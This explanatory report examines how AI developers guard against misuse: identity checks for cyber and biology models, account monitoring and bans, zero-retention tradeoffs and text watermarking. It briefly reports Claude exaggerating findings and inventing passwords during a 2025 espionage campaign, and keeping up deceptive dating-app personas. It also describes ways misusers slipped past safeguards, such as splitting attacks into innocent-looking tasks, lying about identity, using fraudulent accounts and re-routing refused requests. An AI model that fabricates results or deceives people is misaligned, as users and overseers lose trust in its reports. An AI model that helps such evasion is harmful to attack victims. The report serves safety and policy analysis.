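OpenAI's programme for computer-security work, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak, has the best-documented procedure for checking who customers are. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves.

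Individual applicants begin by proving who they are. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check through the company Persona, along with the "know your customer" checks used in banking and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Organisations instead fill in an OpenAI form, where they identify themselves and a contact person, explain what they want to use the models for, and agree to legal terms. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran. American law separately bars both companies from dealing with people and organisations under US sanctions.

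An approved applicant gets a tier of access but can later lose it. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. The ID check ties a real person to the account, and the key makes it much harder for someone else to take over the account with a stolen password. People who stop meeting the conditions keep their ordinary ChatGPT account but have to apply for Daybreak again, with no guarantee of approval.

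OpenAI's earlier scheme, the organisation verification it introduced in 2025, was simpler. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that it checked organisations but not their individual users. A company could therefore pass the check and let anyone use its account.

### What OpenAI's vetted users can do

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers Daybreak has had since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate safeguards that screen security requests on the public service. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is better at some kinds of attack research and refuses less often.

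OpenAI measured the difference with its own set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The public version of Sol complied with 1.5% of them and the Blue version with 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor. Removing Sol's outer safeguards therefore hardly changes how often it complies with the most dangerous requests, because its refusal training still blocks nearly all of them. An impostor in Blue would get little help with requests like these, while an impostor in Red would get help with almost all of them. The test doesn't measure how well a model does the job once it agrees to help, and it is little guide to Blue's value for everyday defensive work such as analysing malware.

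The rules have become stricter as the models have improved. Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and refuses less often only for Red users. On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it rates as "Critical". Researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Organisations in Red need separate approval to use this model and can connect only from network addresses on an approved list.

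OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, but gives no breakdown by tier. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the public bodies with access to its cyber models.

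### Anthropic's limited releases

By contrast, Anthropic started with a model that the public couldn't use. In early April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 Project Glasswing partners, which scanned their own code for flaws, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended access in June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

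Anthropic has since released the same underlying model under two names. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explains that Claude Fable, for paying customers, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and passes requests in those areas to a less capable Opus model. Claude Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations, such as security teams and life-science researchers. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to check them for misuse. Unlike the public version that Li and colleagues proposed, Fable keeps the hazardous knowledge behind stronger safeguards.

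Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Security teams get access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, where an organisation's tier determines which kinds of security work it may do. By 1 December, verified US public-sector teams could also use it on Amazon's government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

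Limited release is one way to give defenders the "adaptation buffer" that AISI described. By their own count, some participants in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, but Anthropic hasn't published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. A smaller case from Poland is better evidence of reduced harm. The national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

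Even this success mostly shows what the models can do for defenders. We could credit the vetting only if we knew that attackers wanted the same models, failed to get them and had nothing nearly as good.

### Copying Claude through false accounts

The largest known failure of customer checks involves distillation, in which a company copies a rival's hosted model by sending it millions of requests and training its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic forbids this, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

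Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns. Each of Anthropic's account figures in the table covers only part of a campaign or a short period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
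| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, more than ten times the February figure, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms, but that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims.

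Companies object to copying for commercial reasons, but it also affects other kinds of misuse. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or computer security even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If this is right, false accounts at one company help create a less guarded model that misusers can turn to instead.

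Some of this traffic should have stood out. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's traffic was less conspicuous. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. It used 5,380 accounts, so each sent fewer than six requests a day on average, about what an ordinary user might send.

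Bans didn't end the campaigns either. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the other. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that let dozens of life-science researchers use Claude from regions Anthropic doesn't serve. The operator was back within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

These cases are evidence only against light checks. Anthropic can require ordinary users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Until then, a false identity and a stolen payment card may be enough to get access. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had observed no attempts to copy either model.

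That is encouraging but doesn't settle much, because individual vetting may stop some kinds of misuse more easily than others. A laboratory that wants to copy a model needs millions of exchanges, usually from thousands of accounts, and it could hardly get thousands of false organisations through vetting. But a criminal gang looking for software flaws might need only one approved account for a week.

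### When the account is genuine

Better document checks wouldn't help when a real customer shares, sells or loses access. Anthropic found that one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

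Companies can also hide who owns them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need to pass any check for that part of its copying.

OpenAI's hardware keys make it harder to steal an individual's account, and its list of approved network addresses makes it harder to use GPT-6 Cyber from other addresses. Neither stops an approved employee from passing on what the model produces.

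### No measurement of how many misusers the checks stop

Nobody seems to have measured how many bad actors customer verification stops. Anthropic's figures cover only the accounts and exchanges it caught, so they leave out people who gave up at the identity check and people who passed it and were never found. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, let alone how many of those meant harm.

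A check's error rates matter because most applicants are presumably honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten mean harm. A check that rejects 90% of the misusers and 5% of the honest applicants would stop nine misusers, turn away about 500 honest people, and admit one misuser, who could resell access to the other nine.

A developer could at least partly measure how well its customer checks work by hiring testers to apply under invented identities and as shell companies, then publishing how many succeeded and how much time and money they spent. Sharma and colleagues did something similar for classifiers when they paid strangers to break them. Without such tests, it is hard to say whether getting past the checks takes an attacker an afternoon or several months.

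### Checks on buyers of computing power

The developer of an open-weight model can't verify its users, because they don't need to contact the developer after downloading it. But users still need computers, and many rent them. In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to apply "know your customer" checks to clients who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. A cloud company can also cut off a client's access to computing power, which isn't possible with a chip that has already been sold.

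In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report when those customers trained large AI models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

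Such a rule would be most useful against organisations training large models, since they need enormous amounts of computing power for months. It would do little to stop people who run or alter an existing model. For example, the retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used to test filtered models took far less computing power than any threshold cloud companies could reasonably enforce. Resellers and shell companies would cause the same problems for cloud providers as they do for AI developers.

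### What the checks cost honest users

Customer verification requires people to hand over information that they can't easily replace if someone steals it. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, by Popular AI and Geudens, recounts how criminals bribed customer-support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025 and obtained images of customers' identity documents. Even customers who had protected their passwords were exposed. A register of people with access to advanced hacking models would presumably interest spies as well as thieves.

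Cryptography could reduce the loss of privacy from these checks. Researchers have designed credentials that let people prove a fact about themselves, such as holding a professional licence, without revealing their name. A developer would still need some way to recognise a banned user who returned, and someone would have to issue the credentials.

The checks also exclude people. Project Glasswing at first had no Indian members, although India's software-industry body, Nasscom, reportedly argued that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Meanwhile, India's securities regulator had to set up a task force to assess the risks from tools like Mythos. Anthropic included India when it expanded access in June, and in November Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it could use Mythos 5.2. But the company has more than 3,500 employees, so its success is weak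 evidence about whether a small laboratory could get access.

Money is a barrier too. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while independent maintainers of open-source software are left to deal with the flaws that automated tools find. OpenAI has taken some steps to offset this. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. The company also says it is using significant computing power to find and fix open-source flaws for free. A volunteer may benefit from these repairs without being able to choose which software gets them.

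Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection gets stronger as open models improve.

Honest users who fail a check may have little recourse. OpenAI once removed Blue access from some individuals because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for fraudsters to learn how to pass, but it also keeps honest applicants from finding out what went wrong.

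### Proving identity and deciding who qualifies

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* classifies access control as a measure taken when a company deploys a model, separate from governance. That fits detecting forged documents, securing accounts and linking thousands of false customers to one organisation, but not deciding who deserves access. Better research can improve the first three while the rules about who may use a model stay the same.

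The life-science platform that Anthropic banned in May shows the difference. Anthropic began investigating after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilian scientists, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Such research might lead to a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to use the research to make a weapon. A perfect identity check would have confirmed who the scientists were and where they worked, but someone would still have had to decide whether to help them.

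Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Its reasoning is sound, because classifiers can't reliably infer intent. But these programmes need criteria for trust, and AI companies now mostly write their own. The companies have a commercial interest in admitting large customers, and their decisions affect which hospitals, universities and countries can use the best defensive tools.

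Governments can also decide who may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Two weeks later it allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). An organisation that had proved its identity and stated a legitimate purpose still needed the government's approval.

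## Watching for misuse and closing accounts

Checking a customer's identity doesn't reveal how they will use the model, so developers of hosted models also monitor each account over time for signs of misuse and ban people who break the rules. Unlike a refusal, a ban usually comes after the misuser has had some help. How much it achieves depends on how early it comes and how easily the person can start again.

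### From a flag to a ban

The process begins with a flag from a classifier that screens requests and answers, or from staff, published sources or other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp about a group in Cambodia running investment, romance and gambling scams.

Investigators then look for related requests and for other accounts that the same people may control. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an account with a randomly generated email address signed in through proxy servers that a group of banned accounts had also used.

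Next, people review the activity to work out what the users were doing and, if the evidence allows, who they were. If they conclude that the users broke the rules, the company closes the accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists two further steps: improving the safeguards using what the investigation found, and sharing the findings with governments and other companies where relevant. For example, after finding people who used Claude to develop weapons software, Anthropic added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. An investigation can therefore also make the service harder to misuse for people the investigators didn't identify.

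Linking accounts can also lead a company to close harmless ones. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but the team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The company says that in its weapons cases it bans every account it can link to an actor, so it presumably closed those eight too. This is reasonable if one team controls all nine, but strangers can share a proxy server, so linking accounts by proxy server could get unrelated people banned.

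### What many requests reveal

A series of requests can reveal a plan that no single request would. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software and then, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask any of these questions. Together they give an investigator a reason to look further, but they don't prove that someone is planning an attack.

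Fraud can be even harder to see in one exchange. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like an ordinary role-play or companion app's, and conversations showed neither the deception nor the charges for messages. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. A classifier reading one exchange at a time could hardly have stopped this without also blocking innocent role-play, but thousands of personas running through many throwaway accounts are much easier to notice.

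Monitoring can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attacks made up of hundreds of similar attempts, which software can detect only by examining many requests together.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

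1 − 0.95^n

which is about 64% for twenty attempts. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance is only about 23%. The model refuses equally often in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the ban.

The improvement lasts only as long as the ban keeps the attacker out. An attacker who opens three more accounts gets fifteen more attempts and is back at 64%. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get, which is a good reason to combine monitoring with customer verification. Real attempts also aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures.

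### Rare misusers and false alarms

Automatic bans would be faster than investigations, but for rare kinds of misuse they would mostly ban innocent people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one user in a million is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of dangerous users but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among a million users, it will probably flag the dangerous one along with about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

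Checking the flagged accounts against a second source of evidence helps a lot. If that source also caught 99% of dangerous users and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones, about ten innocent users would remain for each dangerous one, few enough for someone to examine every case. This assumes the two sources make unrelated mistakes, but a virologist who works abroad and connects through a proxy might set off both.

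The same detector does much better against common misuse. If one user in a thousand ran scams, it would flag only about one innocent person for each scammer. Monitoring should therefore work better against fraud than against biological weapons, while data filtering and classifiers work best in biology.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of monitoring. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using a system built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The system divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the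 operators lied to Claude about who they were. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, a rate no human hacker could match. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The early argument that software can't see a user's intent was right about the individual tasks, but the campaign as a whole revealed the group's intent.

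By then, a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so warning the victims may have done more good than the ban. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and could presumably connect them to a different model.

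Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. This obstacle didn't come from monitoring, and it will shrink as models become more reliable.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. The share of actors that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six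 months to 56% in the second.

Anthropic takes this rise as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. It could also mean that the company got better at finding serious attackers. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the 832 are not a random sample even of the accounts it banned. The company also devised the risk score.

The study is more useful for showing which warning signs don't work. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, comparable to many medium-risk actors, although Anthropic's own score gave it the maximum of 100. Whether people used a chat window or a programming tool also made no difference to the risk. A better sign was whether an attacker had built a system that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human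 input, but the standard catalogue of techniques has no entry for this. Monitoring needs continuing research into what dangerous use looks like, because a list of known techniques becomes outdated.

### Weapons and biology in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is.

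Banning an account may achieve little if the ban comes late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and for longer-range missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but the group had already built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

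The report also describes five biology cases in which the difficulty was deciding what counted as misuse. One was the chikungunya research that led to the ban on the life-science platform. Another involved a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help people spot a dangerous natural strain early or create one. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's better models for this work, and the company thinks the older models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

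In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, largely for medical aims such as new painkillers, but the same methods could also have produced new toxic compounds. The classifiers allowed most of this work by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic said the people in the five cases were working scientists and that it was not asserting they intended harm, but it closed their accounts. In the toxin cases, it cited its rule against using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

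That rule allowed Anthropic to act without deciding what the scientists intended, but it is a poor substitute for judging their intent. It shuts out a scientist working on a harmless vaccine in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, and it does nothing about the same worrying experiments in a country that it does.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for harm. However, McPhillips reported for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that all 35 involved "potentially concerning activity". Readers of such stories could easily mistake the number of projects examined for the number of threats.

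### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, using an automated chatbot and people who typed requests into ChatGPT. In the same round of bans, OpenAI closed accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

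Some of the campaigns were hardly reaching anyone. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, used to write social media posts about electricity prices, data centres and American tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response, and there was no sign that the campaigns had spread beyond one platform. Closing these accounts may therefore have prevented very little harm.

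Google also publishes threat reports. OpenAI welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports in its own June 2025 edition, because each company sees only part of the misuse.

### What the reports leave out

A company can report only the misuse it finds. It could estimate how much it misses by paying testers to run mock campaigns and counting how many its staff catch, but none of these reports includes such a test.

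It is even harder to know how much harm the bans prevented, partly because some misusers go elsewhere. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned had already arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, its developer returned and added a test to make sure that sensitive biology requests went to more permissive models instead of Claude. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people it investigates may use different models at different stages of their work. Chinese influence operators favour open-weight models they run themselves, according to the company, and no developer can monitor those.

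Companies can make it harder for people who misuse AI to switch between hosted models by warning one another, as Anthropic did when it found that the dating-app studio was using several companies' models.

Outsiders can check few of these claims. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. The complaint is largely fair for the biology cases, since Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. The cyber cases are easier to check. Anthropic published web domains and other traces that security researchers can look for, and two months earlier Microsoft had separately described one of the attack methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi. But nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations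 or find out which cases it left out.

David Stiefel, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that tries to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, was more favourable in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He welcomed real cases in a debate that often relies on hypothetical ones. He was most encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attempts and used them to improve its safeguards. He concluded that the risks described were still manageable.

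Stiefel is right that the report is better evidence than speculation, and Anthropic's admissions about the Yemeni group's offline software and the returning platform make it more credible. But the report includes only cases the company detected, so it can't be used to judge whether the risks are manageable, which also depends on the cases nobody found.

### Monitoring customers whose data the developer doesn't keep

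Looking for patterns requires a record of past requests, and some business customers had contracts that forbade keeping one. Under *zero data retention*, the developer discards each request and answer after processing them. Banks, law firms and hospitals often want this because they have strict rules about who may see their information. It also appeals to misusers. The life-science platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its researchers were asking, and those researchers could still reach Claude through such services after the ban.

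Developers can run checks on requests from zero-retention customers, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explained that the company's existing checks judged each interaction individually. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for review, because the law requires it to report such material.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all customers of its most capable models to let it keep their requests and the models' answers for 30 days. In a risk report that Axios quoted, the company called this essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. It also expected the requirement to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for patterns across conversations without keeping readable data.

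Two weeks later Anthropic changed course. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it acknowledged that many companies, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention, and it announced a system that would leave the data with them. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention. So for almost three months, some customers presumably used one of Anthropic's strongest models without the kind of monitoring the company had called essential. Commercial pressure seems to have mattered more than the safeguard during that time.

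The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, opened as a public beta on 23 November. The customer keeps 30 days of requests and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans this data for signs of sophisticated attacks, for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds any, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm and the IDs of the suspicious transcripts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that these cases contain none of the requests or answers themselves.

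The customer's own security staff then investigate and report back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the conversations.

This should work well when the customer is the victim. If a criminal steals a bank's access key, or one of the bank's AI agents starts breaking into systems by itself, the bank has a strong reason to act. Its staff are also more likely than Anthropic's to know whether a suspicious series of requests was part of a planned security test. But the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out when Anthropic announced the system. The article added that Anthropic hadn't said how long a period each scan would cover, which affects how much an attacker could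 hide by spacing out requests.

On Anthropic's own platform, the system applies to requests through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files and batch job results, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). A misuser who spreads a project over several organisations' accounts may also be harder to detect if each organisation's records are stored separately.

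The system is weakest when the customer is the misuser, because the alert then goes to the misuser. Anthropic would know its software had found something, but would have to rely on the customer's explanation or cut off access without reading the conversations. A front company like the one MiniMax used to resell American models would have little reason to explain honestly, so Anthropic would have to exclude it when deciding which organisations are eligible.

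## Marking AI output so that its origin can be checked

Closing an account doesn't remove the fake photographs or cloned voices that its owner has already posted online. To deal with those, developers and lawmakers have turned to *provenance*, which is information about where a text, image, sound or video came from, including whether AI made it. Provenance is meant to limit deception by letting a viewer, a newspaper or a social media platform check where something came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from producing a fake.

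### Signatures, hidden marks and guesses

One way to record the origin of a file is to attach a signed note to it. An industry coalition created C2PA, the most common standard for such notes, which many products show to users as "Content Credentials". Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) compares the note to a birth certificate. The program that makes a picture records its own name in the note, along with a short number computed from the picture, which would be different if anyone changed the picture. The program then signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signer wrote the note and that the picture hasn't changed.

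Such a note is very hard to forge without the secret key, but it is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A screenshot, for example, copies the picture without the note.

A *watermark* is a statistical or hidden signal in the content itself. An image generator can change many pixel values by amounts too small to see, and an audio generator can make similar changes to frequencies. According to Infostart, detection software can still find these patterns after someone crops, resizes, compresses or screenshots a picture. A watermark therefore survives many changes that destroy a signed note.

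A third approach uses no mark, only a detector that guesses from the style of a text or picture whether AI made it. OpenAI released one for text in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, in a class of 100 students, ten of whom had used a chatbot, it would have caught two or three of the ten and wrongly flagged about eight of the others. OpenAI withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate.

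Those figures are old, but some of the difficulties will last. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that style detectors do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and may flag non-native speakers more often. The detectors also depend on differences between human and machine writing, which may shrink as models improve.

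A developer could keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for a match, instead of guessing whether the model wrote a given text. But many business customers don't allow the developer to store their conversations.

### A watermark made of word choices

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work uses as a comparison.

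A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one. Before each draw, the watermarking software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The green part contains a fraction γ of the tokens, for example half. The same previous token always gives the same division, so a detector can reconstruct it later. The software then adds a small constant δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2.

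If two words would fit equally well and only one is green, the model now picks the green one about 88% of the time. The boost has little effect when one word is far more likely than the rest. For example, if "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" before the boost, the model will still write "Obama" about 93% of the time even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The text therefore stays sensible, but the mark is weaker wherever the wording is predictable.

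The detector doesn't need the model, only the rule for dividing the vocabulary. It counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A person who doesn't know the green lists will choose tokens from them only by chance, about γT times. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of these tokens is above γT.

With γ = 0.5, a human writer would use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, and the denominator of the formula is √50, or about 7.1. A text with 140 green tokens has a z of about 5.7, which about one in 130 million human texts would reach by chance. If somebody rewrites the text so heavily that only 108 tokens are green, z falls to about 1.1. Roughly one in eight human texts would score that high, so the result is inconclusive.

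Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed flagging a text only when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about three human texts in 100,000. In a test with δ = 2 and about 500 watermarked and 500 human texts, all news-like and about 200 tokens long, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts and flagged none of the human ones. This is much better than OpenAI's withdrawn detector, although the model in the test was small and nobody had tried to disguise its writing.

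Most of the misses were predictable texts, such as a hockey report full of set phrases or a passage that the model had memorised from a human author. Program code has the same problem, since there are few ways to write a simple loop. Repetition can cause the opposite error, where human text looks watermarked. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name forty times will be flagged unless the detector counts each pair of words only once.

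The mark also survives light editing. For a simpler version of the method, which forbids red tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that even someone who knew all the lists would have to change about a quarter of the tokens in a long text to erase the mark.

A developer has to decide whether to publish the rule for dividing the vocabulary. If it does, anyone can check a text, but they can also see which words to avoid. If it keeps the rule secret, it has to run the detector for everyone else and watch for people who use it to test whether their edits have removed the mark.

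### Google's trial on 20 million answers

For a while, text watermarks were used only in research, partly because companies feared they would make chatbots slower or worse. Dathathri and colleagues at Google tested for these effects in the company's chatbot, Gemini, using a watermarking method called SynthID-Text.

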